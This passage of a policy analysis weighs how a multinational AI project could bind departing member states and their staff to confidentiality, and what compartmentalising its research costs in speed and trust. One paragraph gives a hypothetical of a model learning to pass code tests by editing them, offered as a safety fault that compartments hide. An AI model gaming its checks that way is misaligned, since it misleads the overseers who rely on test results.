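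Cutting off a member's access when it announces its withdrawal won't work against a government that hides its plans and tells its staff to learn as much as they can first. Expiry dates give some protection here, because most of the member's staff would see other compartments' work only after a delay. The project could also act on warning signs, such as a governing party's promise to withdraw, though it would sometimes cut off a member that then decided to stay. If the project waits, each extra month of access advances the departing staff's knowledge by about 10 per cent at g = 3 and about 21 per cent at g = 10.

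## Confidentiality duties after a state withdraws

Cutting off access early limits what a departing member learns in its final months, but its staff still know what they learned before then. The remaining members can restrict the use of this knowledge only through legal duties that continue after the member leaves. International law does not clearly impose such duties by itself, so the founding treaty needs to include them.

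### The default in treaty law

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Ending a treaty "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty" (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987), but they keep any right, obligation or legal situation created by carrying it out. When one state withdraws from a treaty with several members, the same rule applies between that state and each of the others from the day it leaves.

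Suppose a member leaves a joint project owing $50 million in contributions, a month after showing a secret file to an outside company. It still owes the money and is still responsible for the leak. It is less clear whether it may show the company another file the day after it leaves. A state has to go on keeping a secret, so the former member could argue that secrecy counts as further performance and that its duty ended when it left. The other members could reply that they acquired a lasting right to secrecy when they shared the file.

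Both arguments are plausible. The project would not need to win this dispute if the treaty had a survival clause, which keeps a duty in force after membership ends. Article 70 permits such clauses because it applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise and the parties have not agreed otherwise.

### Survival clauses in four agreements

Governments have written survival clauses for shared technology and for classified papers. None of the four clauses below sets an end date, and they differ most in how a state could enforce them.

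| Agreement | What survives | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Space Station, 1998 | Limits on using and disclosing marked data and goods | The partners, by consultation, or by arbitration if those concerned agree |
| NATO security of information, 1997 | Obligations that members have "already contracted" | No procedure |
| EU–UK classified information, 2021 | Protection of everything the two sides exchanged | The two sides, by consultation |
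| Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, 2020 | EU rules on secrecy, restricted use and erasure | Arbitrators and the EU's Court of Justice, with financial penalties |

The Space Station agreement, which the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1998) reproduces in full, comes closest to a joint engineering project. Each partner builds its own parts of the station, and under Article 19 the partners give one another the technical data they need. The supplying agency can mark data as protected for reasons of export control, commercial secrecy or national security. If the reason is export control or commercial secrecy, the mark can limit the recipient to using the data for its responsibilities under the agreement unless it has written permission for another use.

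A partner may leave at any time with one year's written notice. According to JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), the Japanese space agency's copy of the exit terms, a departing partner's duties under Article 19 continue unless a withdrawal agreement changes them. Read strictly, a mark that limits use to a partner's responsibilities under the agreement leaves a former partner no permitted use, because it no longer has those responsibilities. But the former partner does not have to return or delete anything.

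Canada has an additional duty because the station depends on its equipment. If Canada leaves, it must quickly give the United States the drawings, documentation, software, spare parts and tools needed to run that equipment. A joint AI project could copy this term for any member in charge of a national module, so that the module's code and logs stay with the project.

Article 19 suits data that one partner made and then gave to another. In an AI project, people from five countries might develop a training method together, and no single state would be the supplier with the right to mark it. The partners also normally exchange data on interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions. In AI, that exception could cover some of the project's most valuable knowledge.

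NATO's agreement handles joint work better because it covers classified information that NATO originates as well as papers from its members. An annex to the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, as published on Latvia's official legal site, Likumi.lv, defines information as "knowledge that can be communicated in any form". This includes what an officer remembers from a briefing, but probably not tacit knowledge, which nobody can mark as secret.

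A state that leaves the NATO agreement remains bound by obligations it has "already contracted", but the text does not specify whether these include protecting every document it received. The agreement also has no rules on inspections, disputes or the return of documents. If a former member misused a secret, the others could protest or stop sharing secrets with that state, but it would already have stopped receiving most of them.

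The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021), which covers classified information, resembles many bilateral agreements between governments but is worded more clearly. It requires both sides to keep protecting everything they exchanged, even after the agreement ends. Only the side that supplied a document can agree to lower its classification. Security officials from each side visit the other to assess its precautions. A side that suspects a leak must report it immediately, investigate and share the results.

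These procedures work between governments that both want to prevent leaks. They would work badly against a departing member that wanted to use the secrets, because its own officials would investigate the breach. That member could also delay inspections indefinitely, since both sides have to agree on when visits take place.

The Brexit Withdrawal Agreement is the only one of the four that negotiators wrote for a departure already under way. Under the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), the EU's rules on classified information still apply to what Britain obtained before the transition period ended in December 2020. British public bodies must also follow EU rules on confidentiality, restricted use, storage and erasure for other data they obtained by then. Britain may not transfer certain encryption products that use classified algorithms to other countries. Both sides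 reaffirmed in November 2026 that they would implement the agreement in full, in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026).

It also has by far the strongest enforcement. If three months of consultation fail, either side can take a dispute to five arbitrators, whose ruling binds both. Under the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, the arbitrators must refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, and a dispute about EU secrecy rules would probably raise such questions. A side that ignores the ruling may have to pay a penalty. If it still refuses to comply, the other side can suspend most of its own obligations under the agreement, or parts of other agreements between them. According to a UK government legal position paper on the 2018 draft, the retained EU rules have the same legal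 effect in Britain as in member states. A company harmed by a breach could therefore sometimes seek damages in a British court.

However, the process can take more than a year, as the Institute for Government points out. The deadlines add up to fifteen and a half months, with three months for consultation, 15 days to appoint the panel and 12 months for a ruling, not counting any time at the Court of Justice. If training methods improve threefold each year, the newest AI recipe would by then be about four times better than the misused one. In urgent cases, the arbitrators try to rule within six months.

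### How Britain lost access to Galileo

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its basic signal, but only governments and armed forces can use its encrypted Public Regulated Service, which should keep working even if an enemy jams the other signals. *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit* (Besch, 2018) reports industry estimates that Britain had paid about 12 per cent of the annual budget since 2003 and received about 15 per cent of the contracts by value. One company in Britain made the satellites' navigation electronics, and another developed encryption for the restricted service.

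Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, but the EU began to exclude it from Galileo's secure parts two years earlier. In January 2018, according to *Brexit costs Britain data center for Europe's satnav system* (2018), diplomats voted to move the backup security monitoring centre from Swanwick in southern England to Spain. Britain had won the centre, which was due to become fully operational later in 2018, in a 2010 competition (Stone, *Brexit*, 2018). The centre is now at a Spanish aerospace institute near Madrid (Le Journal de l'Aviation).

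The European Commission also kept British officials out of discussions about Galileo's security after 2019. Its secretary-general wrote in January 2018 that their involvement "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. For the next round of satellite contracts, the EU included a clause letting it cancel without penalty once a supplier was no longer based in a member state. Besch explains that the clause effectively prevented British companies from winning contracts while Britain was still a member.

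The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* continued the exclusion. EU law still applied to Britain during the transition period, but the agreement let the EU withhold sensitive security information about programmes that would continue afterwards. The EU had to notify Britain but did not need its consent.

The UK government objected to the exclusion in its *Technical Note* of May 2018. It pointed out that the two sides had already agreed to keep protecting classified information after Brexit, and regarded the exclusion as a sign of distrust. It also warned that even a temporary exclusion would do permanent damage, because Britain could not vouch for parts that others had designed in its absence. Peter Selding, the editor of a space industry publication, was more sympathetic to the Commission, telling Euronews (2018) that any prudent programme manager would have left Britain out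 of some of the discussions.

The Commission therefore did not treat a survival clause as a reason to keep sharing new secrets. Such a clause covers what the departing member already knows, and the temptation to break it grows with the value of that knowledge. A joint AI project would have an even stronger reason to cut off access early, because its recipe changes faster than a satellite system does.

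Britain responded by restricting its own contribution. Research Professional News (2018) reported that the UK Space Agency had told 13 companies not to work on designing or developing Galileo without its approval. The British government also estimated that excluding its industry from secure work could delay the programme by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost, although it had an interest in high estimates. The two sides also disagreed about money. They had left Galileo's satellites out of the 2017 Brexit financial settlement, and Britain now wanted to discuss its past payments if it lost access.

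As an outsider, Britain could still apply to use the encrypted service, as Norway and the United States were doing. But EU rules bar outside states from making the service's most sensitive parts, and the British government insisted that it could not rely on a system whose security it could not check itself. A former member of an AI project might refuse a sealed model for the same reason.

Britain studied building its own satellite system but gave up the plan in 2020, so the Galileo case does not show how much British engineers' knowledge would have helped a rival. It is also a limited guide to what happens when a host state leaves, since a backup centre is far easier to move than a large data centre.

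### What former staff owe

A treaty binds states, so a government has to pass its own law or use contracts to bind the people who know the secrets. Canada passed such a law for the Space Station, the *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (Justice Canada, 1999). Under section 8, anyone holding confidential information that a partner provided may not knowingly pass it on, or let others see it, without the provider's written consent.

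Section 8 would leave two large gaps if a joint AI project copied it. It prohibits sharing information but not using it, so an engineer who worked alone to train a model from a secret recipe would not break it. It also allows sharing that is necessary to administer any other act of parliament. A departing member with a similar law could pass an act creating a national AI programme, and its returning staff might then legally share the project's secrets within that programme. The state would still be breaking the treaty, but its own courts might have no grounds to punish anyone.

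The project can also have each employee sign an agreement not to use or disclose its secrets, even after leaving the job. The agreement could send disputes to arbitrators outside the employee's home country, though an award would have little effect on someone who stayed at home and owned nothing abroad. Holding back part of each salary until the secrets expire would avoid this problem because the project would already have the money. But the employee's government could easily reimburse them for the lost pay.

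Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Compartments help an owner prove this, because an access list is good evidence of such steps. The law can also apply to a company that knowingly receives a stolen secret, which makes it useful when a returning researcher joins a firm with customers or offices abroad. But courts generally let people use the ordinary skill and experience they gained in an earlier job, so the law offers little protection for research judgement or debugging skill. It also doesn't stop a laboratory from using a method it found independently.

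Immunity may hinder all these remedies. International organisations usually protect their staff from lawsuits and prosecution over official acts, so that no government can put pressure on them. The Brexit arbitrators have this kind of immunity. A researcher whose job included moving files between sites might claim that copying a particular file was an official act. Giving the file to a ministry after returning home would not be an official act, but prosecutors might need evidence about the copying to prove the disclosure. The founding treaty could deny immunity for the unauthorized removal of secrets and let the remaining members waive immunity without the departing member's vote.

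The home state may still decline to prosecute, and many states do not extradite their own citizens. The Space Station agreement partly addresses this for serious misconduct in orbit. If an astronaut harms another partner's citizen or equipment, the affected state can ask to consult the astronaut's home state. The affected state may then prosecute if, within 90 days, the home state agrees or fails to give assurances that it will pass the case to its own prosecutors. The treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear community, goes further on secrecy by requiring a member to prosecute people who leak protected information if another member asks it to.

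A joint project could adopt both rules, but a government would still be unlikely to punish its own researchers for briefing it. The rules are more useful against leaks to anyone else. A former member that has kept the project's secrets for its own programme does not want its researchers to sell them to a third country, so it has its own reason to enforce the law.

### What these duties can achieve

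Legal duties are most useful for protecting files. A project can list every file that a departing member's staff downloaded and require that member's government to return or delete them. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, but an official certificate of deletion makes it more serious if inspectors later find one on a government server, because the state can't easily claim that it overlooked the file.

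The duties can also discourage a departed state from openly using what it learned from the project. It may hesitate to let its companies sell a model abroad, or publish a paper on how the model was trained, if either would reveal a breach. This deterrent is weaker for a secret military programme because it doesn't sell its models or publish its research.

Deterrence depends on how likely the project is to prove a breach. If using a secret is worth V to the former member, the chance of proof is p, and the member would lose benefits worth L, the threat outweighs the gain only when

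p × L > V

Suppose that using the secret would save a departed state $500 million. If the secret is in a file and the chance of proving its use is 90 per cent, the threatened loss has to exceed about $560 million to deter the state. If a researcher remembers the secret and the chance is 10 per cent, the loss has to exceed $5 billion, which is probably more than a project could withhold.

A breach is hard to prove from a trained model because the weights do not record how they were produced. Copied data is the easiest breach to prove. The project could hide 1,000 invented eight-digit codes in its data set, each following a distinctive sentence, and later prompt the former member's model with those sentences. With one try at each code, a model that had never seen the data would have about a one-in-100,000 chance of guessing any of them, so several correct answers would be close to proof. But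 a model may not memorize codes that appear only once, and a former member that knew about the codes could remove them before training.

A setting that a former member remembers leaves much weaker evidence of copying. Suppose inspectors think it equally likely that the former member copied the project's data proportions or worked out its own. They then learn that the two sets of proportions closely match. If nine in ten copiers and three in ten independent laboratories would show such a match, the chance of copying rises from 50 to 75 per cent. That might justify more questions but not a heavy penalty. The inspectors would also need the former member's training records to find the match.

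### A workable clause

The terms below combine the most useful parts of the four agreements with the expiry dates for different kinds of AI know-how. The periods are judgements, and negotiators would probably change them.

| Element | Suggested term | Precedent or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No use or disclosure of listed secrets, whether in files or in memory, and whoever created them | NATO's definition of information |
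| Return and deletion | Return files and equipment within 30 days, with a minister's certificate that no copies remain | Erasure rules in the Brexit agreement |
| Handover | Give the project the code, logs and tools of any national module | Canada's exit terms for the Space Station |
| Duration | Until each secret expires, and for weights until an open-weight model matches them | Most AI know-how loses its value |
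| Audit | Inspections on fixed dates for two years, and the right to test the former member's public models | EU–UK visits, without the power to postpone them |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration, with an interim ruling within 60 days | Brexit arbitration is too slow for AI |
| Lost benefits | Loss of remaining refunds, licences and model access after a proven breach | Suspension of obligations in the Brexit agreement |

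An expiry date makes the duty easier to accept. A state might refuse to promise that its researchers will never use a training method, particularly if every company might know the method within two years. It could more reasonably promise to wait two years, and the project would lose little by agreeing.

The project needs to keep something the former member wants for as long as the confidentiality duty lasts. If it owes a former member $900 million for its share of the hardware, it could pay in three equal yearly instalments, so that the former member would still have $600 million to lose after the first payment. The treaty should set the refund, because otherwise the members would have to negotiate it during the departure, as Britain and the EU did. A host state would be harder to influence, since it may already hold project hardware worth more than any refund.

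The treaty should also explicitly authorize the early cut-off. Britain argued that its exclusion from Galileo was inconsistent with the 2017 deal on its continued participation. A departing member could similarly argue that cutting off its access during the notice period breached the treaty and so released it from its duty of secrecy. To prevent this, the treaty could keep that duty in force during any other dispute, including one over whether the project had the right to expel the member.

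## What partitioning costs in research speed

Compartments slow a joint project's research from the first day, even if every member stays, whereas confidentiality duties place little burden on it until a member leaves. Nobody seems to have measured how much compartments slow an AI laboratory, so the evidence comes from the recollections of OpenAI staff, a few studies of companies, and an episode in American patent history.

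### Where the time goes

Duplicated work is the easiest loss to estimate. Suppose there are a hundred plausible ideas for improving a model, and four teams each pick thirty at random to test. By comparing lists, the teams could cover all hundred with twenty tests to spare, but if they can't compare, they will cover 76 on average (100 × (1 − 0.7⁴)), and the other 44 of their 120 experiments will repeat another team's. Repeats can still be useful, because two teams with opposite results have probably found an error. But somebody has to see both results to notice, and the access lists may not let anyone do so.

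Ideas that nobody combines are harder to count because they leave no record. A rough substitute is to count possible conversations. A project with 160 staff has 12,720 pairs of colleagues. If it puts them in ten closed compartments of sixteen, only 1,200 of those pairs, about 9 per cent, may discuss their work. Most of the other conversations would never have happened or would have led nowhere. But some of the best ideas come from people who know different things, and compartments can prevent those ideas. Leo Szilard complained about this kind of loss after the war.

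Partitioning slows debugging because the engineers looking for a fault may not have access to the compartment it came from. Suppose a model's error rate jumps during training, and the cause could be in any of five compartments. An engineer with access to all five who checked one an hour would find the fault in three hours on average. If each check means asking another team that answers the next day, the search takes three days on average. A $480 million run that lasts a hundred days uses $4.8 million of computing a day, so leaving the chips idle during the search would waste about $14 million. Faults caused by an interaction between compartments are even harder to find. For example, a batch of repeated web pages might do no harm at one learning rate but ruin the run at a higher one. The data team and the pretraining team could each check their own part and find nothing wrong.

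Approval queues grow much faster than the number of requests. Suppose each compartment has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day and averages ten minutes per request. With 30 requests a day, the reviewer is busy for five hours and the average wait is about 17 minutes. With 45, the reviewer is busy for seven and a half hours and the average wait is 150 minutes. (The average wait is the average review time multiplied by b/(1 − b), where b is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. This assumes requests arrive at random and vary in length.) Sharing reviewers between compartments would shorten the queues, but each reviewer would then see more of the project.

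Delay was also the main complaint of the five people interviewed for *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm. The researchers had expected staff to say that restrictions led to worse decisions or less creativity. On one software project, every copy of the source code carried an identifying tag so that the laboratory could trace a leak. The tags worked, but they delayed distribution of the code and lengthened the project. Staff also lost time when they worked with researchers in a developing country whose rules required encrypted messages, because HP's own auditing rules favoured readable ones. A joint project with eight members might have to reconcile eight sets of rules like these.

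Five interviews at one site are weak evidence, and HP Labs was already fairly open. Its director said the laboratory had deliberately let many employees see quite sensitive information because the benefits outweighed the risk. But a joint project would also face the conflict described in the study. Companies protect their inventions partly by keeping them secret and partly by staying ahead of competitors, and security rules that cause delays make it harder to stay ahead.

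### Fewer people to catch a mistake

Restricting access also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. If each person who reads a piece of training code has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw, forty readers will catch it 87 per cent of the time, and ten readers only 40 per cent. These figures hold only if readers spot flaws independently. Colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same flaws, and a compartment is likely to be full of such colleagues.

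Some safety problems are visible only to someone with access to several compartments. For example, a model learning to repair broken programs might discover that it can pass the tests by editing them. The reinforcement learning team would see its scores rise, while the safety team would notice it sometimes changing files nobody asked it to touch, which looks like a minor bad habit. Anyone who could read both the grader's code and the safety team's examples would probably work out the cause in an afternoon. The two teams are in a similar position to the workers at Oak Ridge, who did not know why their uranium was dangerous.

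People sometimes break the rules to prevent this kind of harm. A research engineer at HP Labs described going to colleagues who were about to make a serious mistake and saying, "I am telling you something I really shouldn't tell you". The engineer would do this only within HP, and said that some information could never be revealed to outsiders, however badly they would suffer without it. In a joint project, it is unclear whether staff would treat a colleague from another member state as an insider or an outsider.

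The project could make the exception official by letting anyone who suspected a danger tell a safety team with access to every compartment, without asking permission, and record the disclosure afterwards. That team would be another integration point. An AI agent could do some of the searching and report only that two compartments' results look suspicious together. But a person would want to see the evidence before stopping an expensive training run.

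### OpenAI's tents

The nearest AI evidence comes from OpenAI, which used what its staff called "tenting" while developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024. The Financial Times described the practice in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that account, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), tenting closed off code, data and even conversations between teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only staff cleared for o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it in shared office space.

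One insider told the newspaper, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." SiliconANGLE reported that the restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. OpenAI later loosened them, and the same insider said that over time more people were allowed to see the particular things they needed without seeing the rest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described its security measures as a general investment, not a response to any specific incident.

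This evidence is testimony, and nobody quoted says how many weeks tents delayed o1. People who find a rule irritating may overestimate how much it slows their work. OpenAI also had no second team building the same model without tents, so even its managers could only guess at the delay.

The complaint suggests that a tent around a whole model causes the most trouble. People inside can combine ideas and trace faults, but everyone outside loses access to all of it. That suits a company worried about leaks from the rest of its staff. It would do little against a departing member with even one well-placed person in the tent, because that person would have access to everything. OpenAI's later approach of granting access to each thing separately is closer to what a joint project needs, but it takes more work because somebody has to decide what each person should see and revise the decision as the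 research changes.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose the patent and, under a later rule, go to prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this change to measure how secrecy affects later inventions.

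Officials picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have misled Gross. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical field, and checked whether the difference between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one from mid-1945 was secret for only a few months.

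For firms that did no research under contract to the government's wartime science office, later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940, after allowing for general differences between those years. By another estimate, the 1945 inventions received about 1.65 times as many citations. Most of the damage to follow-up research seems to have been temporary. Inventors who filed three or four years later built less on the inventions with long secrecy, but the difference then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up work rather than permanently preventing it.

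Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. The catalogues contained about 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents, but in 1944 and 1946 they contained almost none from secret patents. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Researchers in a joint project might similarly avoid a compartment if nobody outside it could use or admire their results.

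The orders did achieve their purpose. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become markedly more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the government was lifting the orders.

Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations for firms with government research contracts, which may be the most relevant result for a joint project. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention, particularly with military suppliers, and they had a customer who wanted the work to continue. Scientists in a joint project would be in a similar position, so a good procedure for exceptions might prevent much of the loss. But secrecy may have had an effect that the study could not detect, and citations are an imperfect measure. Patent examiners added most of them, so they show which inventions were closely related, not what inventors had read. The study also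 concerns secrecy between firms, whereas compartments separate colleagues. The 15 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much a joint project would slow down.

Any one of four agencies could have an application made secret, but lifting the order before the end of the war required all four to agree, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. Expiry dates on a joint project's restrictions would guard against the same tendency.

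### Work that is useful only inside the firm

Some companies give local staff work that is of little use elsewhere, so they don't have to hide their research from them. Zhao (2006), in *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, investigated why American companies were opening laboratories in countries where courts did little to stop copying. In interviews in Beijing and Shanghai in 2002, researchers seemed relaxed about theft. Some said that imitators couldn't steal the work because it relied on years of experience inside the company. Others asked why anyone would want to. Intel's Chinese laboratory, for example, wrote basic software that ran only on Intel's chips.

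To see whether this was common, Zhao examined about 237,000 patents from 1,567 American firms and counted how often each firm's later patents cited its own earlier ones. A high share of such citations suggests that an invention is most useful together with the firm's other technology. According to a 2003 draft of the study, firms were generally 20 to 30 per cent less likely to cite their foreign inventions in their later patents than their American ones. However, they cited inventions from countries with weak protection almost as much as those made at home. In a smaller sample of firms with stable ownership, firms were 25 per cent more likely to cite their inventions from weak-protection countries than those from other foreign countries.

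This fits the interviews but does not prove that the firms planned it. Inventors in poorer countries may simply have depended more on the parent company's knowledge. The study also measures where firms used inventions and not how quickly they made them, so it can't show that this arrangement is faster than hiding information.

It does show that the arrangement requires coordination. The Chinese laboratories reported directly to headquarters and kept in touch through regular meetings and conference calls. When a project was close to becoming a product, the company might watch it more closely or move it to another country. This coordination costs money, and it works because one headquarters puts the pieces together. If a joint AI project distributed its training environments this way, the members would have to agree on who combines the pieces, and moving unfinished work away from the people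 who understand it would also cause delays.

### A firm that expects its staff to leave

For years Google made the opposite choice and let its employees see almost every upcoming product on its internal network. In 2017 its sister company Waymo accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of taking more than 14,000 documents before he left to found a self-driving lorry company, which Uber then bought. In *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001), Rønde models a company whose staff may leave for a competitor and examines whether it should accept that risk.

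Rønde's model assumes that the law protects trade secrets only weakly. Employees who share information work more efficiently, but a competitor can obtain the secrets by hiring them. Rønde finds that the firm can benefit from telling fewer employees its secrets, even though it becomes less efficient. The benefit is greatest when efficiency falls only slightly and competition is neither very tough nor very weak.

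A hypothetical example makes the surprising result about competition plausible. Suppose a secret earns a firm $100 million if nobody else has it. To hire an employee who knows the secret, a competitor will offer at most what it would earn from the secret. To keep the employee, the firm will pay at most what it would lose if the competitor had the secret too.

| Competition | What each earns if both have the secret | What the firm would lose by sharing it | What happens |
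|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $95 million | $5 million | The employee leaves, at little cost to the firm |
| Moderate | $55 million | $45 million | The employee leaves, at a high cost |
| Tough | $10 million | $90 million | The firm keeps the employee for just over $10 million |

When competition is tough, the firm can protect itself by raising pay, so it has less need to restrict knowledge. A joint project could not outbid a government that calls its citizens home in the national interest. If the members would be fierce rivals after a split, the project would face the full $90 million loss, so it has the most reason to restrict knowledge in the same case where a firm could rely on salaries.

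Rønde also finds that a firm that restricts information should give employees different information rather than tell some more than others, which favours compartments over an inner circle. This advice is less helpful against a departing member, whose returning staff can pool what they know, and AI research probably needs a small inner circle anyway. The model covers efficiency in a firm that loses staff to competitors, so it leaves out a government's power to recall its citizens and the safety problems that nobody notices.

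Stronger legal protection may reduce the need to restrict access to information. American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, and *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* (Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach, 2025) uses those dates to compare firms before and after adoption. After adoption, firms connected a larger share of their sites to a common management system, and the quality of their information and decisions improved. These systems hold business information rather than research secrets, and a state is harder to sue than a former employee. Still, a joint project could probably manage with fewer compartments if its confidentiality duties were credible.

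### Weighing the loss against the protection

A simple formula shows what a decision about compartments depends on. Full partition is worth its cost if

p × V × d > r × Y

Here p is the chance that a member leaves, V is the value of what it would take, d is the share of that value that is not yet obsolete, r is the share of research output lost to partition, and Y is the value of the project's total output. All five have to cover the same period. The formula favors partition because it assumes that full partition protects everything and that a member leaving an undivided project would take everything.

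The numbers below are illustrative, with values in billions of dollars. In both cases p is 0.1, r is 0.05 and Y is 20.

| | Less valuable secrets | More valuable secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what a member would take (V) | 10 | 50 |
| Share not yet obsolete (d) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss that partition prevents | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Cost of partition | 1 | 1 |
| Is full partition worth it? | No | Yes |
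| Highest r at which it would be | 1.5% | 12.5% |

The last row matters most because nobody knows r. Even a 2 per cent slowdown would be too much if the secrets are less valuable, but the project could accept a 12 per cent slowdown if they are more valuable. Neither the OpenAI accounts nor the studies of companies are precise enough to show where an AI project's slowdown would fall relative to these limits.

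A 5 per cent loss of research speed builds up over time. If better methods would otherwise cut the computing needed for a given model by a factor of three each year, a project that makes 5 per cent less progress will need about 18 per cent more computing after three years (3^0.15 ≈ 1.18). That would add about $86 million to a $480 million training run. Companies outside the project would not be slowed in this way.

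The number of members can also change whether partitioning is worthwhile, because the project bears the cost of its compartments once but they protect it against every member. If each of eight members has a 10 per cent chance of leaving and would take secrets worth $10 billion, of which 30 per cent were still useful, the expected loss is $0.3 billion per member, or $2.4 billion in total, and full partition is worth its $1 billion cost. The compartments may also make members more likely to leave by making them feel distrusted.

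The formula changes most if the parts of the recipe are valuable only together. Zhao models a firm with two such technologies, where the firm loses their combined value only if imitators get both. A joint project could then protect the whole recipe by closing one essential part. Suppose the recipe has ten parts and closing one costs 1 per cent of output, or $0.2 billion.

| Choice | Cost | Loss prevented, less valuable secrets | Loss prevented, more valuable secrets |
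|---|---|---|---|
| Full partition | 1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Close one part, if each is worth a tenth of the total | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Close one part, if they are valuable only together | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Closing one part achieves little if the parts are valuable separately. If they work only together, closing one is worthwhile even for the less valuable secrets, for which full partition was not worthwhile. For the more valuable secrets, closing one part leaves the project $2.3 billion better off, compared with $1.5 billion for full partition.

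The protection figures in the table hold only if the departing member doesn't get the missing part some other way. If it has a chance q of remembering, buying or rediscovering the part, the protection shrinks to (1 − q) times those figures. For the less valuable secrets, closing the part stops being worthwhile once q exceeds a third. Closing a second part as a precaution helps if the two would leak independently, as Zhao assumes for imitators in different countries, but helps much less if the same returning researchers know both.

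The choice of which part to close therefore matters. A large set of graded answers is a much better candidate than the fact that a certain training method works, because any returning researcher would remember that fact. In AI, parts that are valuable only together often have to be developed together, so the people working on the other nine may need to see the tenth. In that case, closing it would reduce output by far more than 1 per cent.

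The formula also leaves out the mistakes that partition hides. Suppose full partition raises the chance of missing a serious safety fault by two percentage points, and such a fault would cost $100 billion. This adds $2 billion to the expected cost, bringing it to $3 billion, so full partition would no longer be worthwhile even for the more valuable secrets. Restricting access to a single data set would add much less to this risk if the safety team could still inspect it.

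## What partitioning costs in trust between members

Partitioning can also make members less willing to stay. If colleagues refuse someone access because of their nationality, that person's government may conclude that the other members expect it to leave. No joint AI project has shown how much this matters, so the evidence comes from the F-35 fighter program, studies of employees and scientists, and one AI researcher's account of changing jobs.

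### Limits by task and limits by nationality

Suppose a Canadian and an American do the same job on a project's evaluation team. If access is limited by task, neither may see the data mixture, because neither needs it. If access is limited by nationality, the American may see it and the Canadian may not. The Canadian can attribute the first refusal to the job. No amount of good work or background checks would change the second, so the only plausible reason for it is what Canada might do. The British government drew a similar conclusion when the EU excluded it from Galileo's security work.

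A cap on how many compartments one member's staff may enter also restricts people partly by nationality, but it is easier to accept than a ban because every member faces the same cap and can choose where to place its people.

The strongest member usually ends up seeing everything despite the partitions, because it supplies much of the staff and may host the machines, and because somebody has to combine the parts. If one or two members also fill the integration posts, the others will notice that the rules limit what they could take if they left but barely limit what the strongest member could take.

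### Britain's threat to leave the F-35

Belfield suggests the F-35 as a model for an allied AI project. The United States led the development of this combat aircraft, and eight partner countries joined in three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they would get aircraft. Britain was the only partner in the top tier, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Unclear for take-off?* (2017).

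Partner countries in the Joint Strike Fighter programme had their own staff inside the programme office, with access to programme information and contractors' data, according to *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. But American export controls still applied to every partner. GAO warned that giving the partners aircraft similar to the American ones would "push the boundaries" of what the United States was willing to disclose.

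The dispute came to a head over software in March 2006, when Paul Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, went to Washington and threatened to cancel Britain's order unless its forces got full access to the aircraft's code. The Washington Times (2006) put the order at 150 aircraft and $21 billion, and reported the fear that without the code the jets could be "switched off" without warning. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that Australian officials also told Congress they would not sign up to the next phase without the technology to operate and sustain their aircraft.

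In a joint statement that May, quoted by FlightGlobal, President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed in principle that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. They left the details for later. In December the Defence Committee was still not satisfied. It recommended that, without firm guarantees by the end of the year, Britain refuse to sign and the ministry put most of its effort and money into a "Plan B" aircraft. Britain had already spent £560 million on the F-35 by that March, according to FlightGlobal.

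Drayson signed on 12 December. He told reporters that within the previous 24 hours he had been assured of an unbroken British chain of command, with no need for American personnel on British aircraft carriers (The Independent). Australia, Canada and the Netherlands had already signed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, U.K. sign next stage Joint Strike Fighter agreement*.

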